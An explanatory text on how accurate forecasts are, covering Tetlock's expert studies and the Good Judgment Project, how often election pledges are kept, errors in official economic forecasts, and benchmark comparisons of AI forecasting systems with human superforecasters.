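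The better experts differed from the worse ones in how they reasoned. Tetlock borrowed two names from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin: "hedgehogs" apply one big idea everywhere, while "foxes" draw on many sources and are less sure of themselves. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report that hedgehogs were far more likely to call an outcome "certain" or "impossible", and that as a group they did worse than random guessing. Foxes did better than random guessing and sometimes beat the trend rule too, though not by much. When an outcome went against them, foxes changed their views by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by about 19%.

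Political ideology did not separate the two groups. In the book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable* (2005), Tetlock writes that "what experts think matters far less than how they think". An assistant therefore has no reason to trust a forecast more because it comes from the left or the right, but it has some reason to distrust one made with total certainty.

The experts were good at explaining away their failures. Many said their prediction had nearly come true, but hardly anyone said the same of a rival's failed prediction. Others said they had made "the right mistake", meaning it was better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock heard similar defences from supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq after the predicted weapons of mass destruction weren't found. Some said the weapons would still turn up or had been moved to Syria, and others said it had been prudent to overestimate them.

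Foxes were especially prone to overestimating probabilities when they considered detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some of the experts whether Canada would break up, then had them consider the same question as a set of scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 158% across the experts and 209% among the foxes. The exercise left foxes no more accurate than hedgehogs, even after the probabilities were adjusted to add up to 100%. Each scenario probably seemed plausible on its own, and a person or AI assistant who answers a question by listing all the ways something might happen could make the same mistake.

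The economist John Cochrane, replying to Gardner and Tetlock, defended hedgehogs, who stick to a few principles. He argued that policymakers mostly need conditional forecasts, such as how much revenue a tax rise would bring in, and that hedgehogs are better at those. His main example was Milton Friedman, who correctly warned in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down. But a famous success chosen after the event does not show how often hedgehogs are right, and Cochrane did not count the ones whose principles misled them. Counting them would be hard, because nobody observes what would have happened under the policy that was not chosen.

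### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's experts had little reason to try hard, so the study could not show how well people can forecast at their best. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to forecast world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran one of the groups, the Good Judgment Project. Its volunteers needed a university degree but no special expertise, and answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012.

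Mellers and colleagues ran experiments during the first two years, in which 199 questions closed. They randomly chose some volunteers for about 45 minutes of training. The training taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average the estimates they could find and watch for overconfidence. They also assigned some volunteers to teams that shared information online. After the first year, they put the top 2%, 60 people they called "superforecasters", into five elite teams.

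The table gives average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so the figures in the table are half of theirs.

| Group | Forecasts from the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
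| In teams, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| In teams, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone did little better than someone who always says 50%. Superforecasters did slightly better in the first week than the untrained people did in the last week, when much more was known. Working in a team helped at every stage. Training helped throughout the first year, but in the second year its effect was clear only in the middle period.

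The superforecasters' scores did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if the superforecasters had simply been lucky. This is good evidence of skill. It is harder to say how much of their lead came from skill, because they also had better teammates and a flattering title. They worked harder too, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Tetlock and colleagues planned further experiments to find out how much the title had helped.

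The project won the tournament by combining its volunteers' forecasts. Its best method put the right outcome above 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. It beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%, and the other research groups by 40%. Much of this advantage came from giving more weight to better forecasters and then moving the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. This last step makes sense if each person has different evidence, because all the evidence together then justifies more confidence than any one person has.

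Good forecasting methods can still score badly on a single question. In September 2011, forecasters were asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a period of that length, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone.

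The results apply to a narrow range of questions. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most were about events between a month and a year away, and IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%. A promise that a reform will bring benefits within a decade is well outside that time frame.

### Words that escape scoring

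Politicians rarely give probabilities. One candidate says a rival's spending plans "could" bring back inflation, and the rival replies that the first candidate's tariffs carry "a real risk" of recession. Each can claim to have predicted the bad outcome if it happens, or to have said only that it was possible if it doesn't. Tetlock and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance, depending on the context.

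American intelligence analysts discovered this problem in 1951, after they reported that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office responsible, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the report what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, according to an account quoted in *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018).

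Later research found the same problem among ordinary readers. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked people to put numbers on the probability words in intelligence reports, and the answers varied widely. Printing a numerical range beside the word in the text reduced the variation substantially. Putting the ranges in a separate table or a pop-up note helped much less, because people tended not to look at them. The European Food Safety Authority, reviewing research for its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, also found that readers tend to take high verbal probabilities as lower than the writer meant and low ones as higher.

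Professionals also disagree about what probability words mean. In the Scottish study *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean a chance of 50% or less. One possible reason is that even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is alarmingly high. Political language probably works the same way. Someone who calls a 5% chance of war "a real risk" may mean that 5% is too high, which is partly a value judgement.

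An assistant that writes "unlikely (about 10–20%)" gives readers a forecast they can understand and later check, as long as the event is clearly defined. "A 70% chance that the economy will suffer" is no easier to score than "the economy could suffer", because the forecaster hasn't defined "suffer" or set a deadline.

### Should policy debates be scored?

Tetlock thinks public debate would improve if people had to make scorable forecasts. Gardner and Tetlock imagine advocates on both sides of a policy stating in advance what results they expect, what evidence would settle the matter and when they would admit they were wrong. Someone would then keep a running record of each person's accuracy. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) made the case again in *Science*. If one side's forecasts are repeatedly more accurate,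 the other side should find it harder to keep arguing as it did before.

Scoring may also make people less extreme. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that tournament participants with strong views on either side became more moderate when they were judged only on accuracy. But they had volunteered to be scored and had no audience to lose. In another reply to Gardner and Tetlock, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that audiences want accuracy at all. He had heard of a large media firm in Washington that gave up a project to track pundits' predictions, supposedly because readers weren't interested.

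Even with willing participants, many important questions resolve too late. Voters choosing between two pension plans can't wait thirty years for the forecasts to be scored. Organisers can instead ask about early signs, such as next year's enrolment, but *Improving judgments of existential risk* warns that this helps only if those events lead to the outcome that matters.

Other questions never resolve, such as conditional forecasts about a candidate who then loses. Even a forecast about the winner may answer the wrong question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking whether the economy is more likely to be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer could be yes simply because voters turn to the opposition when the economy is already bad. The same would be true of the Republicans when they are in opposition. The forecast could be accurate without showing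 whether either party harms the economy, which is what most people who ask would want to know.

Scoring may also lead people to concentrate on what they can score. A question about whether a minister will resign by June is much easier to write than one about whether a school reform will produce better-educated adults. The Brier score also gives little weight to errors about rare disasters. Suppose a policy carries a 2% chance of a banking collapse and a forecaster says 0%. By the algebra given earlier, that error adds only 0.02² = 0.0004 to the expected score. Saying 90% when the true chance is 70% adds a hundred times as much, though the mistake about the banks could do far more harm.

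These objections limit what scoring can settle, but they don't justify the present habit of keeping no score. A dispute over a tax cut includes some claims that can be checked later, such as next year's revenue, and a side that keeps getting those wrong deserves less trust on its other claims.

### When the best forecasters miss

Superforecasters have recently done badly at predicting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. Alexander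 reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September, though formal validation could take several years.

A forecaster who gives an event a 5% chance receives a Brier penalty of 0.90 if it happens, but one such miss proves little. A series of misses in the same direction is more worrying, although the misses are not independent. AI revenue and AI's mathematical ability both depend on how fast AI improves, so one wrong assumption about that pace could throw off all the forecasts. Similarly, a single polling error can throw off election forecasts in dozens of seats.

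Todd's forecasts were also often too low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, and similar to what the Good Judgment Project taught, but these forecasts missed because the faster trend continued.

Forecasters got some things about AI right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%. The result was 40.7%. Most forecasters also correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

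Skill in one field may not carry over to another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed an older set of predictions, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and found that its technical predictions about AI had mostly held up, while most of those about politics and culture had not. This is the opposite of the pattern for superforecasters, whose reputation rests on world politics. Anyone who cites a forecaster's record should check which kinds of question it covers.

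## How often are campaign promises kept and economic forecasts right?

An assistant that can't say whether a politician will keep a promise can still say how often politicians keep promises of that kind. Political scientists have checked thousands of promises and found that parties that win power keep more than half, at least in part. Official forecasters also review their own errors, so an assistant can say how far off a growth or deficit forecast is likely to be.

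### What counts as keeping a promise

Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, followed more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in Canada, the United States and ten European countries. They took the pledges from party manifestos and counted only commitments to an action or outcome that can be "clearly determined to have occurred or not". This definition covers a promise to cut a tax rate to 20% but not a promise to show respect for families.

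Specialists on each country then went through laws, budgets and statistics and classed each pledge as fully, partly or not fulfilled. A government that promised to cut a rate from 25% to 20% but cut it only to 23% has partly fulfilled its pledge.

Identifying pledges and deciding whether they were fulfilled both take judgement. In a test described in an earlier version of the paper (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016), nine researchers looked for pledges in the same Canadian manifesto, and any two of them agreed on 74% of the pledges, on average. Agreement was 93% when seven researchers judged whether parties had fulfilled 40 pledges. But all seven used evidence that one specialist had gathered, so the test doesn't show whether another specialist would have found the same evidence.

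### How many promises governments keep

In the earlier version, parties that went on to govern fulfilled 59% of their 8,547 pledges at least partly. Some pledges were easy to keep, since 755 were promises to leave something as it was, and parties fulfilled 89% of these. The rate for promises to change something works out at 56%.

Some promises also come true whoever wins. In Germany, 45% of opposition parties' pledges were at least partly fulfilled, often because a governing party had promised something similar or because nobody objected. A fulfilled pledge is therefore weak evidence that the outcome depended on electing that party.

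Parties that govern alone keep the largest share of their promises. British governments between 1974 and 1997, all of them single-party, at least partly fulfilled 86% of their pledges. In Sweden, single-party governments without a majority in parliament reached 87%, while a later majority coalition reached 68%. A party that governs alone controls every ministry and doesn't have to bargain with coalition partners who promised something else. In the Dutch coalition of 1994, the Labour Party had promised to raise welfare payments in line with wages, and its Liberal partner had promised to freeze them. The government partly fulfilled Labour's promise and so broke the Liberals' promise.

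After allowing for economic growth, time in office and other differences, Thomson and colleagues found that a party's odds of fulfilling a pledge were about a third as high in a majority coalition as in a single-party majority government. If a party governing alone has an 80% chance of fulfilling a pledge (odds of 4 to 1), a similar party in a coalition has a 58% chance (about 1.4 to 1). Part of this gap may come from differences between countries, because Britain has mostly had single-party governments and the Netherlands always has coalitions. When the researchers compared governments only within countries and also allowed for which party led the government, the gap was no longer statistically clear.

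US presidents' parties at least partly fulfilled just over 60% of their pledges, about the same share as some parties in coalition governments. A president's party governs alone but still has to get its laws through Congress.

The share of promises a government keeps also depends on its time in office. According to the Canadian magazine Policy Options (2025), Justin Trudeau's first government, which lasted a full term, at least partly kept 92% of its promises. His second kept 52%, largely because he called an early election after less than two years, and his third kept 76%. His successor, Mark Carney, had at least partly kept only 9% of 440 promises after a year, according to Université Laval's *Carney Polimeter* (2026). But he had broken only 3%, and most of the rest were still pending. An assistant that directly compared Carney's 9% after one year with Trudeau's 92% after four would mislead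 the user.

Governments also break promises because of events abroad. Thomson and Schneider (2026) report in *Promises Made, Promises Kept?* that governing parties keep a smaller share of their pledges in countries that depend more on the world economy. One of their examples is the British Conservatives' promise, made while EU law guaranteed free movement, to cut net migration to the "tens of thousands". Australia's centre-left Labor Party promised in 2022 to keep tax cuts that the previous government had passed. In 2024, after living costs rose, it roughly halved the cut for high earners and gave the money to people on lower incomes.

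Thomson and Schneider also found that manifestos are vaguer in these more exposed countries, and that voters punish a politician less for breaking a vague pledge than a precise one. Fulfilment rates mostly exclude vague pledges, because researchers leave out anything they can't test. An assistant should therefore not apply a 60% base rate to a promise to "restore prosperity".

### Why people think politicians break most promises

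Most people have a much lower opinion of politicians' promises. An international survey asked whether the people we elect as MPs try to keep their promises, and in 31 of 33 countries more people disagreed than agreed. In Britain, 23% agreed and 44% disagreed, according to ARK's *Role of Government IV, ISSP, Britain, 2006* (2006). The question was about effort, so the answers can't be compared directly with a fulfilment rate.

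Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2018) reports that Germany's 2013 coalition at least partly carried out 148 of the 188 promises in its coalition agreement, or 79%. Only 13% of voters thought it had kept all or a large part of them. The rate looks high partly because the parties had already negotiated these promises with each other, which removes the main obstacle to keeping campaign promises.

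The same voters did better on specific promises. Asked about 15 that the government had at least partly kept, most of those with an opinion got 12 right. The list contained no broken promises, so anyone who answered "kept" every time would have got a perfect score, and the result doesn't prove detailed knowledge. But it suggests that people know of particular successes and still think badly of the overall record. An assistant trained on what people write about politicians could easily pick up the same pessimism, so it should look up how often promises are kept.

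### PolitiFact's promise trackers

PolitiFact tracks individual presidents' campaign promises and rates them by what happened, ignoring intentions and effort. *PolitiFact kicks off the MAGA-Meter to track Donald Trump's promises* (Jacobson, 2025) lists the five ratings. "In the Works" and "Stalled" are temporary. By the end of a presidency, every promise must be rated "Promise Kept", "Compromise" or "Promise Broken".

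The figures for Obama below come from PolitiFact's *Obameter*, and those for Trump and Biden from Jacobson and Putterman (2025), in *Did Joe Biden keep these 99 promises?*

| President | Kept | Compromise | Broken | Kept at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, two terms | 255 | 146 | 125 | 76% |
| Trump, first term | 24 | 23 | 55 | 46% |
| Biden | 33 | 32 | 34 | 66% |

Trump's second term is still under way. In August 2026, PolitiFact's *MAGA-Meter* listed 15 of his 75 promises as kept, 3 as compromises, 3 as broken, 32 as in the works and 22 as stalled. One of the broken promises was to end the war in Ukraine within 24 hours. Sherman and Jacobson (2026), in *Trump said he kept all of his promises. Our MAGA-Meter disagrees*, rate his promise to end taxes on Social Security benefits a compromise because his 2025 law gave older people a temporary tax break instead.

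PolitiFact warns against comparing presidents directly, so the table should not be read as a ranking of honesty. Obama had eight years, and PolitiFact tracked about five times as many of his promises, probably including more minor ones that were easier to keep. Every promise counts equally, whether it is for a commission on court reform or a national minimum wage. Reporters also choose which promises to follow, whereas political scientists try to count every testable pledge in a manifesto.

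Rating outcomes makes the labels easier to defend, but it limits what they show about a president. A president who fights for a bill and loses gets the same "Promise Broken" as one who never tried. A president can also get credit for specific measures while the underlying problem gets worse. PolitiFact rated Biden's promise to expand access to affordable housing a "Compromise", although the shortage worsened during his term.

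### How far economic forecasts miss

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) regularly checks its forecasts against results. CBO (2025) compares its two-year and five-year economic forecasts, some dating back to 1976, with those of the White House and private forecasters. Such a review has to measure bias and accuracy separately. CBO (2023) uses the average error to detect bias, but this can be zero even if every forecast is badly wrong, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The average absolute error measures the typical size of a miss, regardless of direction. For CBO's two-year growth forecasts, it has been around one percentage point a year, which is large for an economy that usually grows by 2% or 3%. Private forecasters have done about as well.

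Deficit forecasts also have large errors. CBO's *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that the agency overestimated that year's deficit by 0.7% of GDP. New tariffs brought in money that CBO had not expected, and without customs duties the error was only 0.3%. CBO says the 0.3% error is about three-tenths of its average over the previous 40 years. A typical error in a forecast for the coming year is therefore around 1% of GDP, or some $300 billion today.

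Small errors in growth forecasts add up over time. If growth falls short of a forecast by one percentage point a year, the economy is about 5% smaller than expected after five years. If federal revenue fell in proportion, the government would collect about $280 billion a year less on today's revenue of $5.6 trillion, which is enough to make many spending plans unaffordable.

Official forecasters elsewhere have tended to be too optimistic. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), founded in 2010, repeatedly expected productivity growth to recover, and it mostly didn't. In November 2025 the OBR lowered its assumption for medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has also usually forecast economic growth several years ahead that was too high.

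The worst errors come in recessions. In April 2008 the IMF expected the world economy to grow by 3.8% in 2009, but it shrank slightly. In March 2020 the OBR forecast British growth of 1.1% for that year, and the economy shrank by about a tenth, though it would be unfair to blame economists for not foreseeing the lockdowns. Zidong An, João Jalles and Prakash Loungani studied forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 and found that forecasters generally realised a recession year would be worse than usual, but underestimated how much worse until the year was almost over. Official and private forecasters did equally badly.

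Government forecasts deserve extra caution because governments use them to promote their policies. CRFB, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, reports in its *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* that President Trump's economic advisers projected growth of roughly 4% a year from 2025 to 2028. CBO (2026) estimates that the economy grew by 1.9% in 2025, so it would have to grow by about 4.7% a year from 2026 to 2028 to meet that projection.

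In September 2025, CBO forecast economic growth of only 1.4% for that year, and Fortune (2025) quoted a White House spokesperson as saying that Trump's policies would "prove the forecasters wrong". Growth was half a percentage point higher than CBO forecast, but the president's advisers were off by about two percentage points.

President Obama's advisers had made a similar mistake. In January 2009 they projected that unemployment would peak at about 8% if Congress passed a stimulus package and at about 9% if it didn't. Congress passed one, and unemployment reached 10%. The economy had already been in worse shape than the advisers realised, so both forecasts were too low. Opponents took the 10% rate as proof that the stimulus had failed, but it didn't show whether unemployment would have been even higher without the stimulus.

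A run of errors can have several causes, though critics sometimes treat it as proof of one. An opinion piece in RealClearMarkets (2026) points out that CBO underestimated corporate tax receipts in five of the last six years, and blames the agency for ignoring the growth that lower tax rates bring. CBO does include such growth in its estimates of major tax laws, though it may assume too little. High inflation and large profits after the pandemic also raised receipts in those years, so we can't tell from the errors alone who is right about taxes.

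### Why a projection is not a prediction

CBO's budget projections assume current law even when nobody expects it to last. The 2017 tax law cut most individual taxes only until the end of 2025. CBO therefore projected that revenue would jump in 2026, although politicians in both parties wanted to extend most of the cuts. Congress extended them in July 2025. CBO had done its job correctly, but anyone who read the projection as a prediction would have expected far too much revenue.

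Before comparing an old projection with the result, CBO adjusts the projection for the estimated effects of laws passed in the meantime. Its published errors therefore understate how far the actual deficit can end up from the number that politicians originally quoted. A president can change many tariffs without a new law, and CBO has usually counted such changes as forecasting errors. Its review for 2025 therefore gives results both with and without customs duties.

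Britain has the same problem with fuel duty. The OBR has to assume that the government will follow its stated policy, which for years was to raise the duty with inflation. Chancellors cancelled or postponed every planned rise from 2011 to 2025. The OBR kept including the revenue in its forecasts, while warning that the government might never collect it.

An assistant that repeats one of these figures should therefore begin with "if the law doesn't change". It should also say whether a change looks likely, which the projection can't show.

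### Did the 2017 tax cuts pay for themselves?

In September 2017 Steven Mnuchin, President Trump's Treasury secretary, said that the planned tax cuts would pay for themselves and help pay down the national debt. That December the Treasury published a one-page analysis projecting $1.8 trillion in extra revenue over ten years, enough to cover the cost of the cuts. But the Treasury assumed that growth would rise to 2.9% a year, partly because of deregulation, infrastructure and welfare reform, so even on its own figures the tax cuts needed other policies to cover their cost.

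Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation expected economic growth to recover only about a quarter of the cost of the 2017 tax law. In April 2018 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would add $1.9 trillion to deficits over eleven years, including interest and the effects of growth.

Since then both sides have found revenue figures that seem to support them.

| Fiscal year | CBO's projection before the law | Actual revenue |
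|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about $3.5 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| 2019 | about $3.7 trillion | $3.5 trillion |
| 2022 | about $4.2 trillion | $4.9 trillion |

In the law's first two years, revenue was about $200 billion a year lower than CBO had projected before the law, which opponents can cite as evidence. Supporters can cite 2022, when revenue was $700 billion higher than projected. But prices rose by more than a tenth between the start of 2021 and the autumn of 2022, and pandemic aid and a stock market boom had also raised taxable incomes. Most of that would have increased revenue under the old tax rates too, probably by more because those rates were higher. The first two years are better evidence because fewer other things had changed, although the gap still includes any errors in CBO's original forecast.

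A better test estimates what would have happened without the law. For the business tax cuts, Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick compared companies whose taxes fell a lot with companies whose taxes fell less. The companies with bigger cuts invested more, so supporters were right that the law would encourage investment. But the resulting growth replaced only a small part of the lost corporate tax revenue.

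In 2017, an assistant could have said that the tax cuts would almost certainly not pay for themselves. It can now say that the evidence strongly suggests they didn't. It should give the growth and investment results separately, because someone may reasonably support a tax cut that loses revenue.

### Turning a record into an answer

Suppose a candidate for US president promises to raise the federal minimum wage, and a voter asks whether it will happen if the candidate wins. The assistant can start with past records. Presidents' parties at least partly fulfil about 60% of their pledges, and in PolitiFact's three finished trackers, 24%, 33% and 48% of promises were kept in full. The assistant then has to adjust for this promise, because a minimum wage rise needs Congress, and in the Senate it would normally need 60 votes out of 100, which neither party usually has. Biden promised $15 an hour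 and could not get it through. A fair answer might be, "It probably won't happen in full unless the candidate's party wins 60 Senate seats or finds a way around the 60-vote rule. Otherwise, I'd put the chance at perhaps 15%."

The adjustment matters a lot, but it is a judgement, and the assistant should explain it. Biden at least partly kept 66% of his promises, yet someone who gave each one a 66% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The overall rate mainly protects against assuming that politicians keep all their promises or none of them.

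The assistant can use the size of past errors to judge a growth forecast. Suppose a candidate says the economy will grow by 3% a year in 2027 and 2028. CBO projects an average of 1.8%, and its two-year forecasts typically miss by about one percentage point. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1.25 points. The candidate's figure is 1.2 points above CBO's projection, or just under one standard deviation, so the chance of growth that high is about 17%.

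CBO's projection assumes current law, so the assistant should also allow for the candidate's plan. If economists expect the plan to add 0.2 points a year, the chance of 3% growth rises to about 21%. The assistant could then answer, "It's unlikely, with about a one in five chance even if the plan becomes law." If a rival from the other party also promised 3% growth, the assistant would start from the same estimate and give a different answer only if the evidence on the two plans differed.

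## How well do AI systems forecast politics and the economy?

When an assistant starts from a base rate and adjusts it to "perhaps 15%", it is making its own forecast, so a voter needs to know how accurate AI forecasts are. The best AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. But those systems research each question at length, and a chatbot that answers from memory does much worse.

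### Tests against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test with two kinds of questions. Software generates "dataset" questions from regularly updated figures, such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. "Market" questions come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price can be read as a probability.

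In 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best model on a sample of 200 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 Brier points. AI had improved by about that much in a year, from 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, to 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

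*AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a blog post by the company Lightning Rod, reports that the superforecasters' median score was 69.3 and that the company's own model came fourth with 67.7. Scores run from 0 to 100, and an uninformed guess gets 50, according to Epoch AI. The two scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.094 and 0.104.

"Indistinguishable" means only that the data can't show who is better. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set was. The institute accepts that this comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

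The market questions have another weakness, because the AI systems receive the current market price with each question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, looked at every entrant with enough resolved market questions by August. Of these, 442 had done worse than the price they were given, and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, reached a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench, but found that superforecasters did add information in the one round with published human forecasts. An assistant that repeats a good market price still gives the user a good forecast, but most campaign promises have no market, so the assistant has to judge those itself.

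The forecasting site Metaculus makes a fairer comparison with humans. In its tournaments, ten experienced "Pro" forecasters answer some of the same questions as the AI systems, or "bots", which can't see the Pros' forecasts. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus used the other questions to pick the ten best bots, then compared their combined forecasts with the Pros'. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for each season so far. A negative score means the bots did worse than the Pros.

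| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

These scores compare how much probability each side gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that the Pros typically gave it roughly a fifth more probability than the bots did, while a score of −0.3 means a difference of well under 1%. The best individual Pros still beat every bot, but their number fell from nine of the ten in spring to four in summer.

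Bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, on 20 August 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks AI is close to competing with the best humans on social and political questions, having written a year earlier that it couldn't. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboard supports the change of mind.

### How an AI forecasting system works

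Most of these systems combine an ordinary model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a program that leads it through a research process. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) calls this program a "scaffold".

Suppose Cassi's system is asked whether a parliament will pass the government's pension bill by 30 June. It first breaks this into smaller questions, such as whether the government has a majority and which votes remain. It then searches for answers and discards pages that are old or irrelevant before making a forecast.

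The model then looks for a base rate, such as how often governments with a majority pass bills of this kind on time, and considers what is different about this bill. In the prompt for its own bots, Metaculus asks the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be "no" and one way it could be "yes". The prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This reminder may guard against the overestimates that detailed scenarios caused in Tetlock's study.

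The system repeats the forecast several times, often with different models, and combines the results. If five runs give 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 90%, the median is 70%, and the 90% run has little effect on it. Combining works best when the forecasts are good and their mistakes differ. Adding weak forecasters can make the result worse. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros, compared with −0.3 for the top ten.

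As a last step, some systems adjust the probability to correct for past errors. If earlier forecasts were too cautious, the system can move new ones away from 50% by raising the odds to a power above 1. For example, a 70% chance means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Raising that to the power 1.5 gives 3.56, which is a 78% chance. A power below 1 moves forecasts towards 50%, which corrects for overconfidence.

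A quick reply from a chatbot may skip nearly all of these steps. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested how well six models forecast without them, using 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and allowing no searching or background information. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved after the middle of 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. That is only modestly better than the 0.216 they would have scored by giving every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes.

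Newer versions of Claude did no better than older ones in this test, even though some of the events happened before the newer versions' training data ended, which should have helped them. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The choice of model seems to matter more with a scaffold. Alexander estimated in November 2026 that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems.

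### Politics and economics separately

Most published scores combine politics and economics with sport, technology and other topics. Li and colleagues report topics separately, but their later period has only 64 questions on politics and 14 on finance. The Claude models scored between 0.165 and 0.219 on politics, close to their overall results. Fourteen questions are too few to draw any conclusions about finance.

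Some evidence suggests that AI systems forecast economic figures better than political events. In May 2026, they matched superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions, many of which use economic data and share prices. They were slower to catch up on market questions, which more often concern one-off events. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the bot team beat the Pros on numeric questions and lost on yes-or-no questions. But only 21 questions were numeric, and not all of those were economic.

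Early rankings can also mislead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March. By April, after more questions had resolved, only one still did.

For American politics, the most direct comparison of AI and human forecasts comes from Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists about the state of US democracy. In July 2026 the experts rated it at 60 out of 100. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that human forecasters on Metaculus predicted the rating would fall to 51 by the end of the year, while two AI systems, Mantic and FutureSearch, each predicted 56. AI forecasters also assigned a higher probability than the humans did to at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator refusing to concede.

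These differences don't show which side forecasts better. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows that Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June, while experts could answer until 27 July and so could have up to six more weeks of news. The project also corrects its experts' probabilities because past ones were too pessimistic. It could correct the AI systems' probabilities the same way once the systems have a long enough record.

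### When the model already knows the outcome

Researchers can test a forecasting system quickly by asking about past events, but the model's training data may already include what happened. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data, and testers often assume that the data includes nothing later. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this assumption isn't safe. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 at first gave no date for that year's meeting between President Biden and Xi Jinping. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that it could have guessed the date from earlier reports.

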